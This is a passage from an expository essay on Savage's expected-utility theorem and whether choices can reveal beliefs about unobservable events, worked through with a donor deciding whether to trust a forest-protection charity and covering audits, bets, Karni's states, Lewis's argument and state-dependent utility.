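| X not honest, audit clean | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | forest not protected, donor pays 1 | −1 |
| X not honest, audit not clean | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | forest protected, donor pays 3 | 7 |

The audit comes back clean with probability 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. If it does, the donor's probability that X is honest rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. Giving to X is then worth about 10 × 0.913 − 1 = 8.13, which is more than 7, so she gives to X. If the audit isn't clean, the probability falls to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23. Giving to X is then worth only about 1.26, so she gives to Y.

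Before she sees the result, the expected utility of this plan is

0.63 × 9 + 0.07 × 7 + 0.06 × (−1) + 0.24 × 7 = 7.78

Without the audit, the best she could do was 7, so the audit is worth 0.78 to her. After a clean audit she gives to X and never learns whether the forest still stands. With probability 0.06, the audit is clean, the forest is lost and her report still reads "protected". The calculation includes this possibility without requiring her to find out about it. She also cannot observe whether X is honest, because either audit result can occur whether or not X is honest.

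If the donor could observe X's honesty directly, her expected utility would be 8.4, as in the earlier table, so no observation about X can be worth more than 1.4 to her. The audit is worth a little over half of that. Her report from the forest is worth nothing, because it is the same in every state. The audit is also worth nothing to the donor who values only her observations. Giving to X has a utility of 9 for her whatever the audit shows, so she would ignore the result.

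A second audit would also help the first donor. If the audits make their mistakes independently, her best plan is to give to X only if both are clean, which has an expected utility of about 8.04. If exactly one is clean, it doesn't matter which, because the probability that X is honest is about 0.57 either way. Savage shows that in problems like this the agent can throw away the individual results and keep only the number of successes, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

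With many audits, the donor could become almost certain about something she will never see. After ten audits, nine of them clean, she would put the odds against X being dishonest at about 220,000 to 1. Savage proves more generally that someone who collects enough independent evidence is almost sure to become highly confident of the truth. But a person who starts by giving the truth a probability of zero will never come to believe it, and no one learns anything from evidence that is equally likely whatever the truth is. The donor should also be far less confident if the audits are not independent. For example, if X has found a way to deceive the auditors, they may make the same mistake every time.

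### What happens if only observable events count

So far the theorem has covered every event, including those the donor can never check. Suppose we apply it only to events she can observe. With a single audit there are four: the audit being clean, the audit not being clean, the event that always occurs and the event that never occurs. The acts are then functions from audit results to consequences.

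If the consequences still record what happens to the forest, giving to X is no longer one of these acts, because the audit result does not determine the forest's fate. The restricted theorem also assigns no probability to X being honest. Savage's small worlds would let us treat "the donor has given to X" as a consequence, but we would then be hiding the uncertainty about the forest inside it.

P1 to P5 still hold under the restriction to fewer acts and events, because each either applies to all acts and events or requires only that the agent prefer some consequence to another. But P6 requires that a sufficiently fine division of the states exist, and Savage notes that a small world may not satisfy this even when the grand world does.

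In the audit, the donor prefers a bet on "not clean", which has probability 0.31, to no bet. P6 requires us to divide the states into events so unlikely that adding the prize on any one of them to "no bet" still leaves it worse than the bet on "not clean". The only observable division is into "clean" and "not clean", and it fails this requirement because adding the prize on "clean" gives the donor a 0.69 chance of winning, which is better than 0.31.

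The same argument works for any sensor with finitely many readings. Some reading has the smallest positive probability. Any group of readings with a positive probability is at least that likely, so we can't make the pieces small enough.

When P6 fails, the donor can still maximise expected utility, but her preferences may no longer determine her probabilities. Suppose there are just three consequences: an unprotected forest for a payment of 1, a protected forest for 3, and a protected forest for 1, with utilities 0, 0.8 and 1. With two audit results, there are nine acts. Any probability of a clean audit strictly between 5/9 and 0.8 gives the same ranking of all nine, so even if we know her utilities, we can't tell from her ranking whether she thinks the probability is 0.6 or 0.69. Gaifman and Liu note that this is usual with finitely many events, but there are exceptions. For example, if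 she is indifferent between betting on "clean" and betting on "not clean", each must have probability 1/2.

Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem allows some finite sets of states, but it doesn't cover the donor's audit. In place of P6, it requires a condition they call solvability. If improving an act throughout an event would change it from worse than another act to better, then there must be some part of the event on which the improvement would make the two acts equally good. The audit violates this condition because the donor prefers a bet on "clean" to a bet on "not clean", and "clean" has no smaller observable part on which the prize would make the two equally good.

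One way to restore P6 is to include the hidden events in the theorem again. The coins in the sealed room provide events as unlikely as we like, even though the donor's audit still has only two results. P6 requires her to rank acts whose consequences depend on the tosses, but not to be able to see the tosses. She can carry out hardly any of these acts.

The other way is to give the sensor an endless sequence of readings. With two possible results per audit, there are four possible sequences after two audits and 1,024 after ten. After 50 audits, even the most likely sequence, all clean, has a probability below 0.4%. With enough audits, every sequence is as unlikely as P6 requires. Savage's own proof also needs events that combine infinitely many others, but Gaifman and Liu show how to do without them. For acts with finitely many consequences, the theorem therefore needs only events that can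 each be settled by a finite number of readings.

The readings must keep varying in ways that the agent can't predict. If the sensor might already be stuck on one reading forever, that endless sequence has a positive probability and P6 fails again. The donor's reports from the forest are an extreme case because, however many she receives, the only possible sequence is "protected" every time, which has probability 1.

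## Can choices reveal beliefs and values about things nobody can check?

Savage's theorem derives the donor's probability that Organisation X is honest from her ranking of acts. Anyone else has to infer that probability from the choices she makes, but nobody can offer her most of the acts in the ranking. Several of the people who first tied probability to choice avoided this problem by considering only events that somebody can check.

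### Bets that somebody can settle

Émile Borel in 1924 and Frank Ramsey in 1926 proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she will bet on it. According to Karni's *States of Nature and the Nature of States* (2016), both required the event to be observable, since otherwise nobody could tell who had won the bet. Borel wrote of offering a bet to anyone who makes "a judgment capable of verification".

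De Finetti made this requirement part of his definition of an event. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) presents his argument as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker names a price p, between 0 and 1, for a statement. The gambler chooses a stake S, pays Sp, and receives S if the statement turns out to be true. She can also take the other side of the bet, and the bookmaker must accept whichever side she chooses. His prices then show his degrees of belief, because if he set a price he thought was too high or too low, the gambler could take the side he thinks favours her.

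De Finetti proved that the bookmaker can avoid a sure loss only if his prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose he prices "X is honest" at 0.7 and "X is not honest" at 0.4. A gambler can sell him both bets for 1.1 and will owe him 1, whichever statement is true.

Since the game ends with a payment, the players must agree beforehand on what would show the statement to be true or false. Flaminio and colleagues call a statement inaccessible if the players can never get information that settles it, and they give all inaccessible statements a "choice-based probability" of 0. For the donor, both "X is honest" and "X is not honest" are inaccessible, so both get 0, although one of them must be true.

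This makes sense if we read the 0 as a price. The gambler pays before anyone knows the result, and if nobody ever finds out, she never gets her money back. So she should pay nothing for either bet, however confident she is about X. But the donor has good reason to pay X, because she is buying protection for a forest, and an honest X will protect it without anyone having to settle a bet.

### Karni's construction of states

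Karni opens his paper by asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and he asks the same about a state that leaves no perceptible trace. He argues that states are useful in a model of decisions only if independent observers can agree on what they have observed. The decision maker need not be the one who acts. For example, anyone can bet on a horse race run by a racing organisation.

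Karni therefore starts from basic actions, which somebody could carry out, and the consequences each could have, rather than from a list of states. A state is then a function that assigns to every basic action one of its possible consequences. This reverses Savage's definition, in which an act assigns a consequence to every state.

In the omelette example, the cook has three basic actions. Breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible consequences and so does breaking it into the saucer. Throwing it away has only one in Karni's version, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states:

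| Basic action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | no omelette | no omelette |
| Break it into the saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

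States 1 and 4 are Savage's two states, in which the egg is good or rotten. In states 2 and 3, the bowl and the saucer would lead to opposite verdicts on the same egg, which can happen if inspections are fallible. A cook who thinks inspections are infallible gives these two states a probability of zero. Karni considers it an advantage that the cook makes this judgment herself, since in Savage's version whoever draws up the table makes it for her.

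Karni's method also shows how to add states when someone discovers a new action. If the cook realizes she could throw the egg away and then crack it open in the bin, each of the four states splits in two, depending on whether she would find the egg good or rotten.

Karni departs most from Savage in the bottom row. Savage distinguished between throwing away a good egg and throwing away a rotten one, but Karni merges these because the cook can't perceive the difference. As a result, Karni's table can't describe a cook who minds wasting a good egg even if she never finds out.

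Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 6 to such a cook and a five-egg omelette 5. Washing a saucer subtracts 0.5, and destroying a good egg subtracts 1. If the egg is good with probability g, using the saucer is worth 4.5 + g and throwing the egg away is worth 5 − g. She therefore throws it away if g is below 0.25. A cook who didn't mind the waste would throw it away if g were below 0.5.

In Karni's table, throwing the egg away has a single consequence, a five-egg omelette, so it has a single utility. If g is 0.4, throwing the egg away is worth 4.6 to her on average, so we could set the utility at 4.6. We would then correctly expect her to use the saucer, which is worth 4.9. But suppose she learns that the egg came from an old box, and g falls to 0.2. Throwing the egg away is now worth 4.8 and using the saucer only 4.7, so she throws it away. If we had kept the utility at 4.6, we would have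 expected her to use the saucer. To describe her correctly, we would have to change the utility of a five-egg omelette every time her belief about the egg changed.

The donor's problem shrinks even further. If consequences include only what she can perceive, each action has only one possible consequence. If she gives to X, she pays 1 and reads "protected", and if she gives to Y, she pays 3 and reads "protected". Only one function assigns these consequences to these actions, so there is only one state and she has nothing to be uncertain about.

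Karni accepts that there may be facts beyond his states, such as whether the tree makes a noise, but he considers them immaterial to a theory of choice if they make no difference to the consequences of any basic action. Whether they make a difference depends on what we count as a consequence. If we include the forest's survival, giving to X has two possible consequences and giving to Y has one, and Karni's method produces two states, one in which X is honest and one in which X is not. So his construction excludes the donor only because he requires consequences to be perceptible, and we could use it without that requirement.

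Karni's own states are not fully observable either, because people can verify only the result of the action somebody took. Nobody can break the same egg into both the bowl and the saucer. If the cook breaks it into the bowl and gets a six-egg omelette, she will never know whether the saucer would also have shown the egg to be good, so she can't tell state 1 from state 2. Karni acknowledges this, giving the example of a patient who has an operation at one hospital and can't find out how it would have gone at another.

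His requirement is easier to defend for contracts. He points out that health insurance pays for treatment based on symptoms and test results, which both sides can check, rather than on an underlying cause that may remain hidden. But a patient can still care about the cause, and a donor can care about a forest without having a contract.

### Perceptible and imperceptible prizes

Even if we reject Karni's requirement, unobservable events make it hard to learn the donor's beliefs from bets. Any prize the agent can perceive, like the dollar paid if X is honest, reveals to her whether the event occurred.

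An event is unobservable only if no feasible act could reveal it to the agent. Any perception she could have after an act if the event occurs must also be possible after that act if it doesn't. An act that pays a perceptible prize exactly when the event occurs violates this condition, even if the prize is delayed or disguised, as long as she can eventually tell that she has won. The agent therefore can't make Savage's usual bets on unobservable events.

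We can sometimes infer the donor's belief about X from her bets on a clue. The audit in the previous section comes back clean with probability 0.9 if X is honest and 0.2 if it isn't. If we know that the donor accepts these probabilities, and her bets show that she expects a clean audit with probability 0.69, we can solve 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.69 to find that p, her probability that X is honest, is 0.7.

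But we can't use bets to check whether she accepts the error rates, because nobody can settle a bet on how often an honest X passes. If she thinks an honest X passes only 70% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, the same bets would mean she trusts X with probability 0.98.

A bet can also use an imperceptible prize, a change in the world that the agent cares about but will never perceive. The donor's gift to X is such a bet, so she can make it without learning anything about X.

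Something still has to make the prize depend on the event. X does this itself by protecting the forest if it is honest. A sealed machine can do it for a coin toss that nobody sees. An inspector who knows whether X is honest could also protect a second forest if X is honest, without telling the donor. But a bet could also be on whether an even number of leaves fell in the forest on a certain day a thousand years ago. If no trace of the answer survives, no person or machine can settle that bet, even if the prize is imperceptible. The donor can still rank bets on the leaves, but nobody will ever see her choose one.

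### Trust or indifference

A bet with an imperceptible prize can reveal what the agent believes only if she wants the prize. Suppose we see a donor give to X, and know neither her probability p that X is honest nor the value v she places on the forest. Leaving out the report, which is the same either way, X is worth pv − 1 to her and Y is worth v − 3. She prefers X whenever

(1 − p)v < 2

Very different donors meet this condition:

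| Donor | p | v | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts X | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Has doubts about X, but cares less about the forest | 0.7 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Cares only about her report and her money | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

We therefore need to know that a donor values the forest at 10 before her choice of X can show that she trusts it with probability above 0.8.

We would learn more if the donor chose Y. Her choice would show that (1 − p)v is greater than 2, so she must value the forest at more than 2 and have some doubt about X. This assumes that she has no other reason to choose Y, such as pride in making a bigger gift.

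We could also raise the price of Y until she changes her mind. The donor with p = 0.7 and v = 10 would pay up to 3 more for Y than for X, because (1 − 0.7) × 10 = 3. But so would a donor with p = 0.4 and v = 5, or one with p = 0.9 and v = 30.

We can separate these donors by adding the option of giving nothing. Suppose the forest will be lost if nobody pays for it. Our donor would pay X up to pv = 7 rather than give nothing. Adding the 3 gives v = 10, so p = 0.7. But this calculation requires that each extra unit of money matters equally to her, however much she has already paid and whether or not the forest survives.

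### Comparing X with an unseen lottery

We can avoid this assumption by keeping the price the same. Organisation Z charges 1, as X does, and its success depends on coin tosses in a sealed room. Suppose we can set its chance of success, q, to any value.

Giving to Z is worth qv − 1 and giving to X is worth pv − 1. If v is positive, our donor prefers Z when q is greater than p and X when q is less than p, however much she cares about the forest. She therefore switches at q = 0.7.

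Five choices are enough to estimate her probability p fairly closely. If we set q at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 in turn, she chooses X, Z, X, X and Z, so p must be between 0.6875 and 0.71875. Once we know p, we can estimate v by varying the price of Y.

A donor who values only her report and her money is indifferent between X and Z at every q. We can't see her indifference directly, because she still has to choose one, and if she happens to choose X every time, she looks like someone who is certain that X is honest. We can tell the two apart by making Z 0.01 cheaper. The first donor then chooses Z even when q is 0. Someone who values the forest at 10 and is certain that X is honest chooses Z only if q is above 0.999.

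The method assumes, among other things, that the donor believes what we tell her about q, which she can't test because she never sees the results. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that Z will take her money and do nothing, she will put its chance of success at 0.9q. She will then switch at about q = 0.78, and we will overestimate her trust in X.

She must also consider a forest saved by Z as good as one saved by X, and value the forest equally whether or not X is honest. If its value to her depends on X's honesty, her utility is state-dependent, and the switching point no longer reveals her probability.

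The donor who wants peace of mind also switches at 0.7, so we can't tell from the test whether someone cares about the forest itself or about believing it is safe. To tell these two donors apart, we would have to offer each donor something that changed her beliefs without changing the forest, such as a drug that made her forget her doubts about X.

The donor based on Alaoui's model, who cares about the forest but would rather not find out what happened to it, also switches at 0.7, because she will not see the result of either gift. So the method reveals the beliefs of several kinds of donor, as long as each cares in some way about how likely the forest is to survive.

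### Asking what someone would do

So far we have considered only choices that the donor really makes, but Savage saw practical difficulties with relying on these. Real consequences can be expensive to provide, and the treatment of experimental subjects may raise moral or even legal questions. In one experiment he mentions, Mosteller and Nogee made sure that every subject would gain money, but kept this secret from them.

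Savage also saw a difficulty in principle. Suppose a hot man would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. If we offer him all three, he chooses the swim, and we can no longer find out whether he would have preferred the shower to the beer. If we then ask him to choose between the shower and the beer, he is choosing which one to add to his swim.

W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage a solution in which the man ranks all three, we draw two of them at random, and he gets whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to report his true ranking. The donor could likewise rank X, Y and several settings of Z, and we would carry out only one gift. But Wallis's method only works if we can deliver whichever act she wins, so the ranking can't include a dollar paid if X is honest.

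Savage accepted asking people what they would do in a given situation, a method halfway between watching them choose and asking them how likely something feels. He considered it a compromise between economy and rigour for a scientist studying how people behave, but exactly the right method for a person checking her own decisions, which was his main purpose.

Hypothetical questions can include bets that nobody could settle. We can ask the donor whether she would rather have a dollar if X is honest or a 0.6 chance of a dollar from a public draw. This works even for the donor who cares only about her report and her money, since she would want the dollar.

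The question must be worded carefully, though, because the donor may imagine that an inspector will visit X to settle the bet. If she thinks the visit will make X behave better, her answer will exaggerate how much she trusts X without an inspection. She should instead imagine that the person who pays out already knows the truth and has had no effect on X.

An outsider also has to trust her answer. A donor who doesn't care about the forest may say that she would pay 3 to protect it, because she won't have to pay it. She has less reason to mislead herself, so the method suits Savage's main purpose better than it suits the outsider's.

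### Lewis on unobserved emeralds

The philosopher David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that even if we knew every choice an agent would make, widely different beliefs about unobserved things would still fit those choices. Schwarz reconstructs Lewis's very compressed argument in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*.

Lewis's argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An act corresponds to the set of worlds in which the agent performs it. Its expected utility is the average value of these worlds, weighted by how likely each one is if the agent performs the act. We can group the worlds so that the agent does exactly the same things in every world in a group. The expected utility of every act then depends only on each group's probability and average value. Within a group, we can move probability freely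 from one world to another, as long as we adjust the values to keep the average the same.

Suppose there are emeralds that nobody will ever observe, and they could be green or blue whatever the agent does. Every group then contains worlds of both kinds. In each group we pick one world with blue emeralds, give it all of the group's probability, and set its value to the group's average. An agent with these new beliefs and values would make the same choices as before, but would be certain that the unobserved emeralds are blue. If we picked worlds with green emeralds instead, it would be certain that they are green.

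We can redescribe the donor in the same way. So far, she thinks X is honest with probability 0.7, and giving to X is worth 9 to her if it is honest and −1 if it is not, for an average of 6. We could say instead that she is certain X is a fraud, and that a world in which she gives to X and the forest is lost is worth 6 to her. Giving to Y is still worth 7, so she still chooses Y.

This second description also fits the comparison with Z. As long as q is below 1, we can say that she is also certain Z will fail, and that a world in which she gives to Z at setting q and loses the forest is worth 10q − 1 to her. She then switches from X to Z at q = 0.7, just as before.

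In this description, how much she minds losing the forest depends on the setting of a machine that failed to save it. Savage's theory rules this out by treating "forest not protected, donor pays 1" as a single consequence with a single utility, whichever act leads to it. We relied on this assumption when we inferred p from the switching point.

Schwarz also thinks the crucial question is what counts as the same act or the same outcome. Savage's theory includes an act that leads to a good outcome if the unobserved emeralds are green and a bad one otherwise, and another act that does the reverse. If the agent prefers the first, it thinks green is more likely.

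But Schwarz doubts that all of Savage's acts exist. Savage assumes that for every possible outcome, some act would guarantee it no matter what the world is like, and it is hard to see how that could be true. And if an outcome is a set of complete worlds, two alternative acts can never lead to the same outcome, because the resulting worlds always differ in what the agent did.

Lewis's argument doesn't carry over directly to theories like Savage's, which use the same state probabilities to evaluate every act. Schwarz guesses that it could be adapted, and in the donor's case it can be, if we let utility depend on the act as well as on what happens to the forest. We can then describe her as certain that X is a fraud whatever she does, and assign utilities to each act that leave her preferences unchanged.

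Schwarz reaches no firm conclusion, but he suggests that we may not need to assume much more to recover an agent's beliefs from its bets. One possible assumption is that the value of a result generally doesn't depend on the choices that led to it. This seems reasonable for someone who cares about a forest. But we can't confirm it by offering the donor more choices, since the strange description can always be adjusted to fit them.

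### What a representation establishes

Whether Lewis's argument is troubling depends on what we think beliefs are. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) attributes to Savage and Richard Jeffrey an orthodox view that preferences are fundamental. On the usual reading, probabilities and utilities are just mathematical constructs that summarise preferences. If two descriptions fit the donor's preferences equally well, there may then be no fact about which is correct.

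Easwaran takes the opposite approach, starting with probabilities and utilities and deriving from them what a rational agent ought to prefer. On this approach, the donor has her probability of 0.7 whether or not anyone can find it out, and it is part of the reason she should prefer Y.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that theorems like Savage's can't establish what an agent believes. Such a theorem shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, but not that she does. We could also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller, even though it isn't one.

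In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer match his beliefs and values.

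Someone might object that a mind couldn't be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a psychological assumption to the theorem, which is their point. They argue that no such assumption will work. If it is a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. If it is instead a definition of "belief" and "utility", those words no longer have their ordinary meanings. Saying that people ought to maximise expected utility would also become trivial, because anyone with "beliefs" and "utilities" in this sense would do so automatically.

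They also point out a limit to the theorem's uniqueness claim. Only one probability function fits the agent's preferences, but many other measures of belief rank events in the same order. One of their examples replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The donor's 0.7 probability that X is honest becomes about 1.33, and her 0.3 probability that X is dishonest becomes about −0.57. She still ranks every pair of events the same way and prefers the same bets, so these preferences don't show that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

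These arguments weaken the case for requiring events to be verifiable. If even a complete set of settled bets can't define a belief, the lack of such bets doesn't show that there is no belief. Meacham and Weisberg note that beliefs are also connected with perception, memory, and emotions such as fear and anger. An outsider could therefore learn something about the donor's trust in X from what she says about it, or from whether she gets angry when others praise it. Her choices between X and Z are still evidence, just as a bet on a football team is evidence of confidence in it, but we have to make assumptions about what she wants to interpret them.

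A defender of the orthodox view could reply that a belief with no effect on choice serves no purpose. The donor who cares only about her report thinks X is honest with probability 0.7, but if there is no audit to bet on, she will never act on that belief. The belief would affect her choices, however, if she came to care about the forest. She would then give to Y at a price of 3, as the first donor does, without having learned anything new about X.

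## What goes wrong if the consequences are whole states of the world?

So far, the donor's consequences have left out whether Organisation X is honest, which was harmless because she doesn't mind how the forest is saved. But an agent that values the world may care about much more than one forest, and the surest way to include everything it cares about is to make each consequence a complete description of the world. Each consequence then includes a state, which is a problem because Savage's theory pairs every state with every consequence, even one that describes a different state.

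Suppose the donor's consequences also record whether X is honest. One of them is "X is honest, the forest is protected and the donor pays 1". No act could yield this in a state where X is dishonest, since X would have to be both honest and dishonest. With two possibilities each for X, the forest and the payment, there are eight consequences, but only four are possible in each state. Savage's theory therefore has 8 × 8 = 64 acts, of which only 4 × 4 = 16 are free of contradiction.

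The proportion of functions that are possible acts shrinks quickly as we add states. If each of n states has its own k consequences, there are (nk)ⁿ functions from states to consequences, but only kⁿ of them are possible acts, or one in nⁿ. With four states that is one in 256, and with ten it is one in ten billion. Every constant act is contradictory, because it would have to yield one state's consequence in all the other states.

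Savage's own examples have a milder version of this problem. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that a constant act that yields a six-egg omelette would have to make a good omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook could perhaps imagine a miracle, but Gaifman and Liu note that he would also have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. With complete worlds, even a miracle would not help, because a consequence that includes the sixth egg's being good can't occur when that egg is rotten.

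### Which parts of the theory need constant acts

P1 and P2 still apply. P1 only requires the agent to rank whatever acts there are. P2 involves replacing one act's consequences in some states with another act's consequences in those same states, so it never assigns a consequence to a state where it can't occur.

Savage defines preferring one consequence to another as preferring the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. Without constant acts, this definition can't be applied, and P3, P5 and P7 all depend on it. P3, for example, is about ranking consequences given an event, but "X is honest and the forest is protected" can't occur given that X is dishonest.

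P4 compares bets on different events for the same prize, so the prize must be possible under both events. If the prize includes X's honesty, nobody can win it by betting that X is dishonest. P6 has the same difficulty, because it assigns the same consequence to each piece of a partition of the states in turn.

Gaifman and Liu observe that deriving the probability in Savage's proof needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to serve as the prizes in bets. His way of assigning utilities needs a constant act for every consequence, because it compares getting that consequence for certain with a gamble. He assumes that all these acts exist without listing this among his postulates. Peter Fishburn noted in 1970 that two states might have no possible consequences in common, and that he knew of no system of axioms that allowed for this. When consequences are complete worlds, this is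 true of every pair of states.

### The man whose wife is ill

In January 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife is gravely ill. Jacques Drèze published their exchange in a 1987 collection, with Aumann's letter titled *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works the case out in detail and calls the man Mr Smith. An operation will either cure his wife or kill her. We can suppose that he is a surgeon and that she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. If she dies, money may mean something else, and Baccelli considers four possibilities:

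| If his wife dies, Mr Smith | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His real probability that she dies | What happens in Savage's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails |
| gives up worldly things | −x | 1/3 | P3 fails |
| no longer cares about anything | the same for every x | 1/2 | his probability appears to be 0 |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | his probability appears to be 1/3 |

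When the prize is $100, the cautious Mr Smith would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 in which his wife survives than on her death, because the first bet has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the second has 0.5 × √100 = 5. When the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death, because the expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. His bets therefore don't rank events consistently by likelihood. The Mr Smith who gives up worldly things would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death, because he would not want the winnings.

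The last two cases are more worrying. All the postulates hold, so nothing in his choices warns the theorist that the probabilities are wrong.

Savage replied that the consequences needed a fuller description, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of just "$50". Money can then be worth more to Mr Smith when his wife is alive, although each consequence still has a single utility. But the theory then includes impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation fails. Savage thought it acceptable to imagine them.

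Baccelli objects to these acts, and also objects that under the new description, state-dependent utility can never make P3 or P4 fail. Savage had presented P3 and P4 as conditions that a person's preferences might violate. Insurance economists often assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and they see no need to redescribe the consequences to remove this dependence.

Savage's agent already has to rank many acts that it can only imagine, so his reply fits the rest of his theory. However, imagining something unavailable is different from imagining a contradiction. Mr Smith can sensibly compare having $50 and a living wife with having $100 and a dead one, but he can't coherently imagine having a living wife in a state where she has died.

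### One set of choices, many probabilities

The fourth Mr Smith is an instance of a general result. Take an agent with probability P and a utility U that depends only on the consequence, and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many states. Now choose any other probability Q that is positive for exactly the states where P is positive. For every act f,

Σ P(s) · U(f(s)) = Σ Q(s) · [P(s)/Q(s)] · U(f(s))

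where the sums run over those states. The two sides are equal because Q(s) cancels. We can therefore describe the same agent as having probability Q and assigning utility [P(s)/Q(s)] · U(c) to consequence c in state s. Every act keeps exactly the same expected utility, so the agent's preferences stay the same and still satisfy all the same postulates. If there are infinitely many states, we can divide them into finitely many events and use one factor for each event.

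Suppose we lower the donor's probability that X is honest from 0.7 to 0.5. The factors are then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 if X is honest and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if it isn't. We'll call the result the wary donor.

| Donor and act | Utility if X is honest | Utility if X is not honest | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original donor gives to X | 9 | −1 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 |
| Original donor gives to Y | 7 | 7 | 7 |
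| Wary donor gives to X | 12.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 × 12.6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 6 |
| Wary donor gives to Y | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.5 × 9.8 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 7 |

If X is honest, the wary donor values the forest at 14 and each unit of money at 1.4. If X isn't, she values them at 6 and 0.6. She might feel that everything matters more in a world where people who promise to protect forests do it.

The tests in the previous section don't distinguish these donors. When the wary donor chooses between X and Organisation Z, whose chance of success we control, she also switches at 0.7. Bets on the audit don't help either. She thinks a clean audit has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, but a payment of 1 after a clean audit is worth 0.45 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69 to her. Giving nothing for certain is worth 0 and getting 1 for certain is worth 1, so she bets exactly as the original donor does, and we could settle every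 one of these bets and still get her beliefs wrong.

If we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state, Savage is right that only one probability fits the agent's preferences. The agent's choices don't show that this assumption is correct, as Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. P3 and P4 don't show it either, because multiplying the utilities in a state by a positive factor doesn't change how the consequences rank in that state. Baccelli (2021) adds in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could assign the same probabilities to every agent that satisfies Savage's postulates and has no null states, and attribute all the differences between these agents to utility.

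On both descriptions, the donor would trade the forest for ten units of money in either state. Her choices reveal how much she values the forest relative to money, but not how likely she thinks it is that X is honest.

An example with two currencies, which Baccelli retells, shows why no description is privileged. Suppose an investor is equally happy to win a dollar if some event occurs or a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, the event has probability 1/2. But suppose a euro buys one dollar if the event occurs and two dollars if it doesn't. She would then rather win a euro if the event doesn't occur. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her either way, the same choices give the event probability 1/3.

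The same thing may explain Savage's discovery that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give probabilities that differ from the grand world's. According to *State-Dependent Utilities*, the two sets of probabilities come from equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant.

### What the impossible acts contribute

If we follow Savage and include X's honesty in the consequences, his theorem does distinguish the two donors, but only because it includes impossible acts. In two of these consequences, X is honest and the donor pays 1, but the forest is protected in the first and lost in the second. The original donor gives them utilities of 9 and −1, and the wary donor gives them 12.6 and −1.4.

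Now suppose each donor has to choose between two bets. One yields the protected forest if X is honest and the lost forest if it isn't, and the other does the reverse. The original donor prefers the first bet, which is worth 6 to her, to the second, which is worth 2. The wary donor is indifferent, since both bets are worth 5.6.

This would settle the question, except that in a state where X is dishonest, each bet yields a consequence in which X is honest. The donors rank all 16 possible acts the same way. So the theorem yields 0.7 rather than 0.5 only because of how the donor ranks acts that contradict themselves.

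### Describing consequences more coarsely

We can avoid contradictory acts by describing less of the world in each consequence. "Forest protected, donor pays 3" can occur whether or not X is honest, so a constant act can yield it in both cases.

This works even for some donors who care about X's honesty. Suppose the donor hates giving money to frauds. "The donor gave to a fraud" could be part of a consequence even when X is honest, because she could have given to a different, fraudulent organisation. The description only has to leave out which organisation it was, though this means it can't capture a special concern about X.

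She might have such a concern if, for example, her brother runs X and his honesty is worth 5 to her regardless of what happens to the forest. She can't affect his honesty, so it adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the expected utility of both gifts. X is then worth 9.5 and Y 10.5. She still gives to Y, and she still switches between X and Z at 0.7. We can leave her brother's honesty out of the consequences without getting her choices or her probabilities wrong, although her utility then omits something she values.

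We get her probabilities wrong if X's honesty changes how much other things matter to her, as it does for the wary donor. So someone has to decide in advance which facts have no such effect, and the donor's choices can't confirm that decision. An agent that cares more about how the parts of the world relate to each other can safely leave out fewer facts.

Replacing every consequence with a sum of money that the agent considers equally good would not help, since Mr Smith's case shows that the value of money can also depend on the state. Gaifman and Liu also think the replacement would give up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate things other than money.

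### Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions

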